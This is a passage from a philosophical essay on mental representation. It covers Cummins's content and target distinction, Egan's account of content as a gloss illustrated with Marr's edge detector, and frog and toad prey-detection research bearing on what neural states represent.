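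Contents are easy to find even without the Nixon example. Logicians can give every expression in a notation a code number, and any machine that adds also simulates the function that takes the codes for two numbers to the code for their sum. The room's temperature is a more ordinary alternative to the strip's than these codes are to the numbers, since the pointer follows the room fairly well as it cools at night or on a cloudy afternoon. So even a perfect definition of directness and a perfect test for cooked-up functions would leave both temperatures as candidate contents.

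### Whether a function would narrow the choice

Cummins argues that it adds nothing to say that a state represents only what the system uses it to represent. He sees the idea's attraction, since it seems to explain why the eggs that go into a hollandaise sauce, and the sauce itself, aren't representations. We could treat them as symbols, but nobody does. Dretske and Millikan both use the idea, in different ways.

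Suppose first that using a simulation means passing its results to another process in the same system. The two processes then make up a larger one, and asking how the system uses the first means asking what the larger one simulates. But the larger process will also have several interpretations. In his next chapter, Cummins makes the same point about including the environment. The extra complexity makes successful interpretations harder to find, but if there is one, there will be infinitely many. Dennett, by contrast, expected that a system with enough connections to its surroundings would in practice have a single best interpretation. They may be counting different things, since Cummins includes mathematical contrivances that Dennett would never consider.

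Now suppose use is a matter of evolutionary history, as it is for Millikan. If two interpretations assign a state to two things with the same structure, they pick out the same physical arrangement inside the system. Natural selection acts only on the physical arrangement, so it can't favor one interpretation over the other. Cummins imagines a rubbish-collecting robot. We could describe it as simulating its surroundings or as simulating some function on numbers with the same structure, and it would collect the same amount of rubbish either way.

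This is a good argument about the numbers, but it does not carry over to the strip and the room. Their temperatures don't have the same structure, because they differed at nine, at noon and at six, and a history of selection can be sensitive to that difference. If householders keep thermostats that make their rooms comfortable and throw out the others, then a model whose strip responds reliably to its own temperature, but whose temperature drifts away from the room's, will stop being sold. So function might narrow the choice of link even if it could never exclude Cummins's numbers. Perhaps it would still leave more than one link, since the successful models also have strips that respond reliably to their own temperature, which is how they keep track of the room's.

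### The revision of 1996

Seven years later Cummins gave up the claim that content is relative to an interpretation. In his next book, in a chapter that follows *More about Error*, he describes a machine that plays chess and makes mistakes. We could instead say that it plays "schess", a slightly different game, without any mistakes. One way out is to say that it does both, each relative to its own interpretation. Cummins adds in a footnote that he took this route in 1989, "I blush to admit".

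Cummins still thinks the manoeuvre is harmless in some cases. A calculator adds 19, 18 and 25. The units come to 22, so it should write 2 and carry 20, but it carries 10 and gives 52. We can call it an adder that misrepresented a carry or a "shmadder" that worked perfectly, and Cummins thinks neither description is much better than the other.

Elsewhere he thinks science needs errors that belong to the animal. A field mouse may do better with a quick system that mistakes many crows for hawks than with a slow one that tells them apart. To say this, we must be able to call the false alarms false. If the state simply meant "crow or hawk", there would be no inaccuracy for the speed to compensate for. We also can't define accuracy as whatever is useful. Light bends at the surface of water, so a trout sees an insect above it in slightly the wrong place. An engineer could design a trout that represented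 the insect's position correctly, but if the trout's jump already allowed for the bending, this change would make it miss.

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) therefore distinguishes a representation's content from its target. The content is whatever shares the representation's structure, regardless of how anyone uses it. The target is what the representation is supposed to represent on a particular occasion, which depends on the mechanism that produced it, which he calls an intender. Suppose a chess program is considering some moves and needs to represent the position they would lead to. It produces a diagram of a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects a good move. The diagram accurately depicts the stalemate, but the program is wrong to apply it to the position after those moves. The same diagram would have been correct if the program had produced it to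 represent the board when that stalemate was on it.

This changes where the choice of link comes in. Cummins's example of a perceptual target is the layout of nearby objects, with their sizes, shapes and distances. This target is distal and doesn't include the state of the retina. But he says that a simple visual system *might* have the function of representing this layout, so the example assumes an answer to the question of how distal the target is.

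Cummins's fuller account of targets comes closer to an argument. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, quotes a passage from it about a traveller who uses a map to get around one place when the map perfectly matches another, slightly different place. The traveller's mistakes are departures from the place being travelled, and the map's perfect match with the other place explains how well the traveller does only because the two places are alike. So the target is the place being travelled. The strip and the room are related in the same way. The pointer matches the strip perfectly, but this helps to heat the room only as far as the strip's temperature resembles the room's. On this account, the target is the room, and the error at noon is an error without qualification.

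A realist should welcome this, up to a point. The argument began from the traveller's success in getting around the second place, just as the thermostat's target depends on our asking how it heats the room. If the thermostat also had a cut-out to protect its strip from overheating, and we asked how that protection worked, the strip would be the target. Whether the theorist's interests still matter depends on whether there is a fact about which of a system's capacities its states are there to serve. Cummins needs a theory of functions to supply that fact, which returns him to the dispute between Dennett and Millikan.

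In his account of content, Cummins accepts that content is never unique, because many things share a structure, but says this does no harm as long as the target is among them. Johnson objects that we can't tell whether content and target match until we know what the content is. Millikan, in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, adds that two objects share a structure only once someone has specified which of their parts and relations count, and what corresponds to what. Without such a rule, the program's diagram could represent any chess position. She thinks the rule has to come from how the system is designed to read its representations. Cummins excludes this because it would make content depend on use, which he fears would leave no room for error. That is a serious reason, but he then needs some other account of the rule.

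Content plays a very small role in the 1996 theory's account of simple detectors. Millikan quotes Cummins's remark that detectors just "light up" when their targets are present. A light that is either on or off has almost no internal structure to share with anything, so its content is little more than a yes or a no, and the target supplies the rest. The cow-responsive neurons in the earlier example are like this if they only fire or stay silent. Whether a given firing is an error about a cow or about a pattern on the retina then depends entirely on which of the two the neurons have the function of detecting.

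## Marr's edge detector: Egan on content as a gloss

Cummins needed a theory of functions to say which link in the causal chain a detector is about, but Frances Egan thinks scientists can explain how people see without such a theory. She starts from the same picture of the adding machine and argues that computational theories of perception and movement work in much the same way. What the states represent in the world comes in only with the gloss. Her main example is David Marr's account of how the visual system starts to find edges. Marr, a pioneer of the computational study of vision, developed the account at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

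### From a row of intensities to a zero-crossing

A computer can store an image as a grid of numbers, each giving the light intensity at one point, and the retina gives the brain something similar. The brain has to find the outlines of objects in this grid. In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Ellen Hildreth (1980) proposed beginning by smoothing the image, taking its second derivative, and marking the places where the result changes sign.

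A single row of six intensities is enough to show the procedure. The second derivative measures how quickly the rate of change is changing. Its equivalent for separate numbers is the second difference, which is the sum of a number's two neighbours minus twice the number itself. In the table, we assume the row continues at 10 on the left and 50 on the right.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
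| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | 0 | 0 | +40 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Intensity after smoothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference after smoothing | 0 | +10 | +10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

At the third place the second difference is 10 + 50 − (2 × 10) = 40, and at the fourth it is 10 + 50 − (2 × 50) = −40. The value changes from positive to negative between them, and this zero-crossing marks where the intensity rises most steeply. To smooth the row, we replace each number with an average of itself, counted twice, and its two neighbours. This makes the rise more gradual but doesn't move the zero-crossing.

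Real images need smoothing because they contain changes at many scales, from the grain of a brick to the outline of a house. Marr and Hildreth wanted to remove detail finer than a chosen scale while making each smoothed value depend only on nearby points. These aims conflict, because the more narrowly a filter limits the range of scales, the more widely it has to spread across the image. The bell-shaped Gaussian curve is the best compromise. For the second step they chose the Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives in two perpendicular directions and gives the same result however we turn the image. One calculation can then find edges in any direction, though it may place an edge slightly to one side if the intensity varies very unevenly along it.

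Smoothing and differentiating combine into a single filter, the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Its value at a distance r from its centre is

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²),

where σ sets the scale. The centre of the filter and the ring around it have opposite signs, so they cancel out when the light is even. Marr thought that certain cells in the retina compute this function. Some of them fire faster when light falls on the middle of their patch of the image and slower when it falls on the surrounding ring, and others do the reverse.

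A jump from 10 to 50 can have several causes. The brighter points may belong to a white wall behind a dark doorpost, the sunlit part of a path next to a shadow, or a white stripe painted on a dark board. Marr and Hildreth list changes in illumination, in the distance or orientation of a surface, and in reflectance, which is how much light a surface sends back. If the six numbers are the same, the filter's output is the same, whatever the cause. Marr avoided the word "edge" at this stage because it suggests a physical boundary. He used it only after comparing filters of several sizes. If zero-crossings turn up at the same place and orientation in several neighbouring sizes, they probably have a single physical cause, because creases, contours and shadows each occupy a definite place in the scene, but that cause may still be any of those on the list.

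### The theory and its gloss

Egan divides an account like this into a theory proper and a gloss. In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, Egan (2018) lists five parts of the theory proper. The first four are the mathematical function the mechanism computes, the algorithms it uses, the structures these algorithms build and maintain, and the processes that operate on those structures. These four describe the mechanism whatever environment it is in. The fifth part, the ecological component, consists of facts about the mechanism's normal environment. In Marr's theory, one such fact is that sharp changes in intensity that coincide at several scales usually correspond to a physical boundary in the scene.

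Egan writes the name of one of the structures, EDGE, in capitals so that she can refer to the vehicle without saying what it represents. We can use the five parts to explain how someone finds a doorway. Light from the doorpost and the wall produces a pattern of intensities, the filter and the later comparisons produce EDGE, and further processes use EDGE to work out the layout of the room. This succeeds because EDGE usually occurs when there is a boundary in front of the person. Egan considers this explanation complete, although it doesn't mention representing anything in the world.

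The statement "EDGE represents edges" belongs to the gloss, and Egan calls it shorthand for the ecological facts. Marr could have named the structure "internal structure 17" and explained just as much, but his readers would have struggled to see the connection with vision. They wanted to know how people see what is where. That question is already about things in the world, and the gloss shows how Marr's theory answers it. Chomsky also regards such talk as informal, but he thinks it serves no serious purpose.

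The theory proper includes one kind of content, which is mathematical. When a mechanism computes a function, we can take its inputs to represent the function's arguments and its outputs to represent the values, as we did with the adding machine. The inputs to Marr's filter then represent numbers such as 10 and 50, and the outputs represent numbers such as 40 and −40. Cognitive content is about things specific to the task under study, such as light intensities, edges or surfaces, and appears only in the gloss.

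Egan uses a theory of how people reach for things to separate mathematical content from cognitive content. According to the theory, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's and plans a movement from the difference. If the hand is 10 centimetres to the right and 20 ahead, and a cup is 30 to the right and 50 ahead, the hand has to move 20 to the right and 30 forward. A mariner who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port can plot a course by the same subtraction. The mathematical content is the same in both cases, but the cognitive content is about a hand and a cup in the first and a ship and treasure in the second.

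The mechanism that computes Marr's filter could also help an animal hear. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Egan (1992) takes an example from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which part of one creature's visual system is physically identical to part of another creature's auditory system. If someone swapped the two parts, neither creature's behaviour would change. Egan concludes that the parts are the same computational mechanism, although we would describe one in terms of surfaces and the other in terms of sounds.

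Mathematical content is neither proximal nor distal. The number 50 doesn't cause anything, so it isn't part of the causal chain from the wall to the retina and into the brain. Which link in that chain a state represents therefore depends entirely on the gloss.

### An edge in the scene or a discontinuity in the image

In 2014 Egan gave EDGE a distal content, writing that it represents a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. She added that if a structure's causes are "too disjunctive", meaning that they are of too many different kinds, the theorist may decide to give it a proximal content. Her example is that zero-crossings represent discontinuities in the image. Such a gloss helps people keep track of what the device is doing at that stage.

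Zero-crossings and edges are different structures in Marr's theory, since a zero-crossing comes from one filter and an edge from comparing several. So in the example, the theorist chooses a proximal content for an early structure and a distal content for a later one. A realist could accept both choices and say that the two structures have different contents. Egan's conclusion requires the stronger claim that a theorist could correctly gloss the same structure with either a proximal or a distal content.

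In 1992, Egan was less willing to allow a proximal gloss. She wrote that a structure's reliable covariation with features of the image does not justify saying that it represents those features, and she found no evidence that Marr was interested in anything other than a distal interpretation. Her later view permits the proximal gloss when it is useful, but she does not specify how many kinds of cause are too many for a distal one. A theorist who finds four too many could use a broader distal description, such as "whatever in the scene causes a sharp change in intensity", which covers all four. So a variety of causes favours proximal content only if the theorist also has some reason to care about the image.

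According to Egan, the choice of content depends most on the capacity the theory is meant to explain. Someone explaining vision will look for properties that affect light, not for pitch or loudness. The content must also be suitably related to the structure, perhaps as one of its usual causes, and later processes must use the structure in a way that helps with the task. For readers' sake, the content should also be easy to pick out and describe, help them follow the process, and keep the explanation simple, even if this means idealising a good deal.

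Theorists can therefore get the content wrong. It would be a mistake to gloss EDGE as "edge" if it had no regular connection with boundaries, or if the brain made no use of it in seeing. But an object's boundary and the discontinuity it produces in the image both regularly cause EDGE, and the later stages of vision rely on both connections. Either content is therefore consistent with the facts, and theorists choose between them according to what their readers need. In her 2018 chapter, Egan expects them to choose a distal cause in most cases, presumably because people usually want to know how an organism copes with its surroundings.

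The choice also affects what counts as an error. Egan's example is a shadow that someone mistakes for an object's boundary in poor light. Suppose the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 comes from the rim of a shadow on a flat path. The mechanism makes no mathematical error in computing the second differences as +40 and −40. EDGE is mistaken if it represents the boundary of an object, but accurate if it represents a discontinuity in the image. It is also accurate on the four-part content Egan gave it, because the rim of a shadow is a change in illumination.

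Egan nevertheless describes the shadow as a case of misrepresentation, so she must be using a narrower gloss there than the one she gave earlier. This is consistent, since the narrower gloss suits the task of finding objects. A realist will want to know which of the two contents EDGE actually has, and Egan's answer is that this depends on the task. On her account, a mechanism misrepresents when it computes its usual mathematical function but, because conditions are abnormal, doing so isn't enough to accomplish the cognitive task. A mathematical error is a different kind of failure, as when a device overheats and computes the wrong value. As with the coin machine, if the gloss is proximal, nearly the only possible errors are faults in the equipment.

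### Edges, shadows and edgedows

Egan illustrates the role of convenience with a story adapted from the philosopher Gabriel Segal. Visua is an imaginary mechanism that works out the depth of nearby surfaces from small differences between the two eyes' images. On Earth its states vary with the edges of objects, and a popular textbook describes it as representing edges. Light behaves differently on another planet, Twin Earth. An exact physical copy there, Twin Visua, computes the same functions in the same way, but its states vary with shadows rather than edges. Tracking shadows happens to help the creatures of Twin Earth see what is where, so Twin Visua is also a visual mechanism.

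The publisher now wants an edition that will sell on both planets. The author can't say that the mechanism represents edges, because Twin Visua does not track them, or shadows, because Visua does not track those. So the author coins the word "edgedow" for a property that covers both, and writes that the mechanism represents edgedows on either planet. Sales on Earth fall sharply. Readers dislike the new word and need a cumbersome appendix to translate edgedows back into the edges they had asked about. The editor gives up a plan for an edition that would suit every planet in the galaxy. Instead, each planet gets its own interpretation alongside a single account of the mechanism.

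The planet, not whoever writes the gloss, determines whether Visua's states vary with edges or with shadows. A realist can accept this, since realists can agree that a mechanism's surroundings help to fix its content. The choice between "edge" and "edgedow" better supports Egan's view. On Earth both words fit the causes of Visua's states, and she thinks an edgedow is just as respectable a natural property as an edge. The only reason to prefer "edge" is that people on Earth have no use for the idea of an edgedow. If she is right, at least one difference in content depends only on what the audience wants to know.

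Poor sales are weak evidence for this, since a book can be correct but hard to use. A realist might also appeal to evolution and argue that Visua helped our ancestors by responding to the boundaries of objects, never by responding to shadows. But every one of those boundaries was also an edgedow, so the realist needs a further reason to say the mechanism evolved to detect them as edges.

The story is more about how content is described than about how distal it is, because edgedows are in the scene, as edges and shadows are. Egan does not consider a proximal gloss here, but one would have applied on both planets without a new word. Visua and Twin Visua both respond to differences between two retinal images, and the textbook could have said that they represent those differences. That version would probably have sold no better, since the readers wanted to know how creatures find their way among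 objects. This supports Egan's view of what a gloss is for. It also shows that the most widely applicable content need not be the most useful. Egan suggests that a science written for every possible planet would probably not assign anything like ordinary content.

The story's largest assumption is that Visua and Twin Visua are the same mechanism because they compute the same functions in the same way. Philosophers who read Marr differently reject this assumption.

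### Burge and Shapiro on what Marr's theory includes

Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that Marr's theory classifies visual states partly by their relation to the environment. If so, two physically identical creatures could be in different visual states because their surroundings differ. Philosophers call this view externalism about mental states.

Egan sets out the case for this reading before rejecting it. A flat pattern of light on the retina is compatible with many three-dimensional scenes, so the visual system can recover the right one only by relying on assumptions that hold in our world, such as that most objects are rigid. The vision scientist Shimon Ullman proved that if an object is rigid, three views of four of its points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine its three-dimensional structure. Externalists conclude that a description of the mechanism has to include the world whose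 regularities the mechanism relies on.

Egan replies that the assumption is "built in" only in the sense that the mechanism succeeds wherever the assumption is true. The same mechanism could exist in a world where most things changed shape as they moved, though it and the organisms that have it might not survive long there. Scientists need to study the environment to discover what the mechanism computes, but this doesn't make the environment part of what the mechanism is. She also points out that Marr gave a mathematical formula as a precise specification of what the retina does from a computational point of view. Marr granted in the same passage that what counts as a reasonable description of the retina depends on your point of view, which fits a pragmatic account of content.

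Egan agreed with externalists that the contents theorists assign to visual states usually depend on the environment, as the story of Visua assumes, but she denied that the theory uses these contents to classify the states. Most people on both sides had assumed that mental states have their contents essentially, and so had thought that the two questions must have the same answer. Burge has remained a firm realist. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity*, a review of one of his later books, reports that he regards perception as a distinctive natural kind discovered by science and explicitly rejects more pragmatic accounts.

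Marr held that we should study an information-processing system at three levels. The top level, which he called computational, concerns what the system computes. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and algorithms it uses, and the lowest level concerns its physical parts. In *A Clearer Vision* (1997), Lawrence Shapiro accuses Egan of mistaking the aims of the algorithmic level for those of the whole theory. He thinks the computational level is essential to explaining vision, and that explanations at that level refer to both content and the environment.

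Egan can reply that the function Marr gives at the top level is mathematical. But Marr also described vision as essentially an inference from the structure of an image to the structure of the world, and he thought a theory of vision should be mainly about the physical assumptions that make this inference possible. These views fit Shapiro's reading better than Egan's early one.

Egan's later account is closer to Shapiro's. In 1992 she treated facts about the environment as assumptions that we add to a computational theory to explain an organism's success. By 2014 she treated them as part of the theory proper, though she still denies that they amount to content. A theorist can say that EDGE usually occurs when there is a boundary, and that later processes exploit this, without saying that EDGE is about the boundary. An externalist may reply that a structure represents boundaries if it regularly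 occurs with them and the brain uses it for that reason. This reply would be stronger if the same facts ruled out the discontinuity in the image as what EDGE represents, but EDGE occurs with the discontinuity at least as regularly as with the boundary.

### Matthen on seeing spheres

Mohan Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, tries to justify distal content without appealing to the theorist's purposes. He first disputes Egan's reading of Marr and argues that Marr gave edges no proximal content. On this reading, an edge in early vision is whatever in the scene causes a sharp change of luminance, and later processing determines whether it is an object's boundary or something else. Matthen thinks this category is unified enough for early vision, so the theorist doesn't have to fall back on the image to avoid an awkward list of causes. Marr's wording is less clear-cut. He wrote that when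 zero-crossings match across several filters, they indicate a change of intensity in the image that is due to a single physical phenomenon, which mentions both the change in the image and its physical cause.

Matthen's main argument concerns a later stage of vision. Suppose the visual system computes a result, C, from the pattern of shading that a sphere normally produces. A lighting trick could also produce C. Someone who reaches for a thing that produces C will cup their hands, and if it is on a slope they will expect it to roll. They have learned that spheres roll, not that things that merely look like spheres do, and they have other ways of telling the two apart, such as touch. Their expectation therefore makes sense only if they took the thing to be a sphere.

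He adds that if children in the Arctic, on the prairie and in the rainforest all came to respond in these ways without much exposure to spheres, we could conclude that the response is innate. "Sphere" would still be a gloss on C, but it would be based on the visual system rather than on somebody's commentary. The lighting effect would then produce an error regardless of what anyone was trying to explain.

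This resembles Bennett's argument from the variety of an animal's behaviour. Cupping the hands and expecting something to roll have little in common except that both are appropriate to spheres, and no pattern of shading would explain why they go together. But the argument already assumes that the expectation is about spheres and rolling, so it uses the content of one mental state to determine the content of another. It also applies better to what a person sees than to an early structure like EDGE, which affects behaviour only through many later stages.

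In *Explaining representation*, Egan (2013) replies to the published version of Matthen's comments but does not discuss the sphere. Her general position suggests she would say that the link between C and spheres helps explain why computing C is useful, so theorists may describe the system as representing spheres. She would probably add that the same mechanism in other surroundings might receive a different content. She does say that to show content is essential to such mechanisms, Matthen would have to examine actual computational models and work out what they imply about changed circumstances, which he does not attempt.

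Egan also suspects that Matthen wants conscious experience to settle what unconscious states represent. Her account allows that experience is representational and that things look a certain way to us, but she sees no reason why the unconscious states that give rise to experience must have content as part of their nature. This is a fair point about EDGE, but it doesn't explain the pattern of responses that Matthen points to. Here the two may disagree less than they seem to. Egan could agree that we need to mention spheres to see what the responses have in common, and say that a gloss serves exactly this purpose.

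Matthen also objected to mathematical content. He wrote that neural networks are too jittery for us to say without qualification that they compute something as exact as the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Egan replies that pocket calculators are noisy too, and that any physical system computes a function only under idealisation. If no neural structure can compute the function even under idealisation, the model is wrong. The reply is reasonable, but it means a scientist has to decide which departures from the function to ignore. Cummins's "shmadder" raises the same problem.

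### The 2025 book

In *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan retains the idea that talk of representation picks out real causes of behaviour. Orlandi presents the book as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, the view that representations are useful fictions. Egan's *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises the position in three claims.

1. Treating a state as a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about.
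2. A state does not have its content essentially. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People always have pragmatic reasons for attributing content.

Egan had held all of this about cognitive content for years, and the main change is how far she applies it. In 2014 she called mathematical content essential to a computational theory, though she allowed that it had a pragmatic rationale. In the precis she puts more weight on that rationale. She now says there is little point in asking whether the structures involved in reaching for a cup *really* represent particular vectors. The description is justified if it captures the causal organisation that makes reaching possible.

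The book also covers beliefs and conscious perception, which her earlier work mostly left aside. According to *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan thinks that we model beliefs as if they were sentences, with a syntax and truth conditions. This helps us predict and explain what people do without committing us to finding sentences in their heads. She also thinks that we classify perceptual experiences by things in the outside world, much as someone might describe an experience as the kind people have when they look at a ripe tomato. She calls this "external sortalism".

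Extending the view to beliefs makes Neander's charge of circularity harder to avoid, because Egan can no longer restrict her account to the inner states that cognitive science posits. If the content of beliefs is also a gloss, the theorist's own aims presumably get their content the same way, from someone else's purposes or from the theorist's further purposes.

The book revisits the problem of identical creatures in different worlds. On Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, the rivers contain "twater", a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Externalists say that a person on Earth thinks about water, while a physical duplicate on Twin Earth thinks about twater. Egan suggests that these contents pick out the same inner state in both people, just as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature.

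The 2025 review objects that the two numbers denote one temperature, whereas water and twater are two substances. This seems to misplace the comparison, since the numbers correspond to the two contents and the temperature corresponds to the inner state that the duplicates share. A better objection is that anyone can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius with a formula, while only the facts about each planet connect the inner state with water or with twater. The review also argues that Egan has no middle position, because either the inner state is the same in both people and she sides with Burge's opponents, or it depends on the environment and her account fails. She had accepted the first option in 1992, at least for computational states.

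A reader of the precis questioned the division between theory and gloss. A mechanism's states correlate with many things, and the ecological component includes only some of them. The reader argued that to choose the relevant correlations, a scientist must already have an interpretation of what the states track. Egan replied that scientists start from a capacity, such as seeing or catching prey, and test hypotheses about which properties matter to it, without presupposing any interpretation of the states. They describe the capacity in terms of content, but it does not follow that their explanation of it must use content too.

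Egan is right that it does not follow, but she conceded in the same exchange that explanatory relevance is partly a pragmatic notion, and relevance determines which correlations go into the ecological component. The theorist's interests therefore have some influence on the theory proper as well as on the gloss.

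## The frog and the toad: many contents, one content or none

Philosophers have argued for decades about what a frog represents when it snaps at a fly. Egan uses the example to show how a theorist's interests affect what counts as relevant. The frog's inner state correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things, and she thinks a theorist may treat any of them as its content. Neander thinks there is a single right answer for such animals, while Noam Chomsky thinks the question is meaningless. Physiologists have studied frogs and toads closely, which makes it easier to see how much of this disagreement is about biology.

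### From the frog's retina to the toad's midbrain

Frogs hunt by sight. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) reported that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at anything of the right size that moves like an insect or a worm. To find out what the eye sends to the brain, they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while the frog faced the inside of an aluminium hemisphere. They attached magnets to small objects and moved them around the inner surface with a larger magnet on the outside.

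They found four main groups of fibres. One group responds to sharp edges, whether moving or still, another only to moving edges, and another to dimming. The group they thought most remarkable responds to small dark objects with a curved outline. They tested one of these fibres by moving a dark square into its patch of the visual field, which was slightly narrower than the square. The fibre responded well if a corner entered first, but stayed silent if a straight side did. The fibre did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They said they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

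That name is distal, but most of Lettvin and colleagues' paper describes the fibres proximally, as carrying out operations on the image in the eye. They compare the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. He is looking at a distribution of light, but his code is for types of cloud, and nobody could work it out by flashing lights at him. The comparison explains why the spots of light that earlier researchers used were a poor choice of stimulus. It does not show that the fibres report bugs, because the man's code gets its meaning from his agreement with the station.

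Neander complains that most philosophers have ignored research since 1959 showing that these animals need much more processing to recognise prey than the retina does. Much of it concerns the common toad. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, compared toads' behaviour with the firing of their neurons. They started with a black square 2.5 millimetres wide and stretched it to as much as ten times that length. A "worm" was a stripe that moved along its long axis, and an "antiworm" was the same stripe moving sideways. The twenty toads tested turned towards the worms much more often.

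The team then compared these counts with the activity of six groups of neurons in the eye and brain. As the worms grew longer, the firing of all six groups changed much as the toads' behaviour did, with correlations of about 0.9. With the antiworms, the correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The T5-2 cells, in the optic tectum, part of the midbrain, had the highest. The highest correlation among the retinal cells was 0.8.

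These recordings came from immobilized toads. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes later recordings from toads that could move. A T5-2 cell's firing rose steeply just before the toad turned towards a worm. Another cell fired briskly before the toad's snap and was silent during it. An antiworm produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Schürg-Pfeiffer's *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* also reports that prey objects activate T5-2 cells best. When researchers electrically stimulated the tectum near these cells, toads hunted with no prey in view. When they damaged a nearby area that normally inhibits the cells, the cells no longer responded differently to worms and antiworms, and the toads treated every moving object as prey.

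### Which firings would be mistakes

Neander calls rapid firing in the toad's T5-2 cells an M-state. This state is the vehicle, and there are several candidates for what it represents. For the frog's equivalent, Egan lists *fly*, *food*, *fly or pellet*, *small dark moving thing*, *temporal stage of a fly* and *undetached part of a fly*. The main candidates for the toad are *prey*, *food* and *something worm-like*, which means something within a certain size range that moves along its long axis. This can include a cricket or a millipede, but not a worm dragged sideways. We can add a proximal candidate, a worm-like pattern moving across the retina.

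| What sets off the M-state | Content: prey is there | Content: food is there | Content: something worm-like is there | Content: a worm-like pattern is on the retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cricket walking past | accurate | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| A strip of beef pulled along lengthwise | mistaken | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| A strip of cardboard pulled along lengthwise | mistaken | mistaken | accurate | accurate |
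| A very wide strip of cardboard, far enough away to look narrow | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken | accurate |
| A stunned cricket pulled sideways past a toad with brain damage | accurate | accurate | mistaken | mistaken |
| An electrode in the tectum, with nothing in view | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Ewert prefers the name "prey detector" to "worm detector" for these cells, because they respond best, but not only, to worm-like things. But he defines prey by the toads' behaviour, as the shapes they turn towards in experiments, and those include black stripes that no ecologist would call prey. His "prey" is therefore closer to Neander's "worm-like" than it sounds, so his choice of name favours the first column less than it might seem to.

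The distant strip of cardboard separates the proximal content from the others, and whether T5-2 cells respond to it as they would to a smaller, nearer strip depends on whether the toad can move. In toads that can't move, the cells respond to visual angle, the share of the visual field that an object takes up. Ewert and colleagues placed the stimuli 250 millimetres away for their recordings, rather than 70 as in the behavioural tests, so a stripe had to be nearly 9 millimetres wide to cover the same two degrees. In toads that can move, Ewert reports, cells in the tectum respond to an object's real size, while cells in the retina still respond to visual angle. A 5-millimetre square at 10 centimetres and a 10-millimetre square at 20 centimetres make patterns of the same size on the retina, but the tectal cells respond to them differently.

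This perceptual constancy, which is the kind Schulte relies on, is evidence against the simplest proximal content, but it doesn't rule out every proximal content. To correct for distance, the toad must use another signal, perhaps from the muscles that focus the eye, and someone could say that the M-state represents a certain pattern together with a certain signal. That content is more complicated than "something worm-like of about this size", but it fits the same recordings.

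Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, orders the candidate contents of the frog's state. The frog responds to small dark moving things in order to catch flies, and it catches flies in order to get food. Contents near the start of this series, which philosophers call "low", are more likely to be true when the state occurs than "high" contents, but the animal has more to gain when a high content is true. The pattern on the retina is lower than any content philosophers usually defend.

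### Three aims and three contents

Egan calls looking for the single correct candidate "something of a fool's errand", because no natural relation favours one. Ken Aizawa gives a reason to doubt the obvious reply that the state must be about flies because flies feed the frog. When Gualtiero asked other philosophers about theories of this kind in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Aizawa answered that a frog may get its flies by representing moving black dots. Black dots are so often flies that snapping at them is worthwhile, so the same history of success fits both contents.

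On Egan's account, a theorist chooses a gloss according to what needs explaining. "Fly" suits an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, "food" an explanation of how the process helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" an explanation of how the mechanism for catching prey works. If a pellet rolls past and sets off the tongue, the frog has made an error on the first two glosses but not on the third. Egan doesn't think any of these verdicts is the real one.

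None of her three contents is proximal, but the third aim, explaining how the mechanism works, would allow one that is. Anyone pursuing that aim has to follow the signal from the retina inwards. Lettvin and colleagues were doing this, and they described most of their fibres in terms of the image. For much of that work, "a small dark patch is moving across the retina" would serve as well as "a small dark thing is moving nearby". So naming the aim narrows the description of the fly more than it narrows the choice of which link in the causal chain is represented.

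### Neander on what the toad needs to represent

Neander starts with a version of pragmatism that she thinks nobody should hold. It says we ascribe the content "prey" if we want to explain how the toad recognises things as prey, "food" if we want to explain how it recognises them as food, and so on. This leaves open whether the toad recognises anything as prey, and if it doesn't, there is nothing to explain.

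Egan's version is better, but Neander objects that only one of the three aims requires us to ascribe content. An ecologist describing what toads prey on needs the concept of prey, but the toad doesn't need to have it. A biologist explaining how toads stay fed doesn't have to suppose that they represent food as food. It is enough that toads recognise a certain visible configuration, that nourishing animals in their habitat often display it, and that recognising it triggers hunting. Neander argues that content matters when we explain a cognitive capacity such as vision.

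This is persuasive, and it fits Egan's own view that the theory proper can explain an animal's success without mentioning content. If so, the words "fly" and "food" in the first two explanations may describe only what is in the pond. An ecologist could count a frog's wasted snaps by recording what it swallowed, without deciding whether any inner state had been mistaken.

A pragmatist could fall back on the claim that content varies from one cognitive capacity to another. The T5-2 cells also help to locate the target, and they send signals that start the toad turning. According to Neander, these further roles add to the content without producing a competing content. The M-state may represent something worm-like at a certain place and also carry an instruction to turn that way. It can then represent what is there correctly but its location incorrectly, or represent both correctly while the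 toad turns badly.

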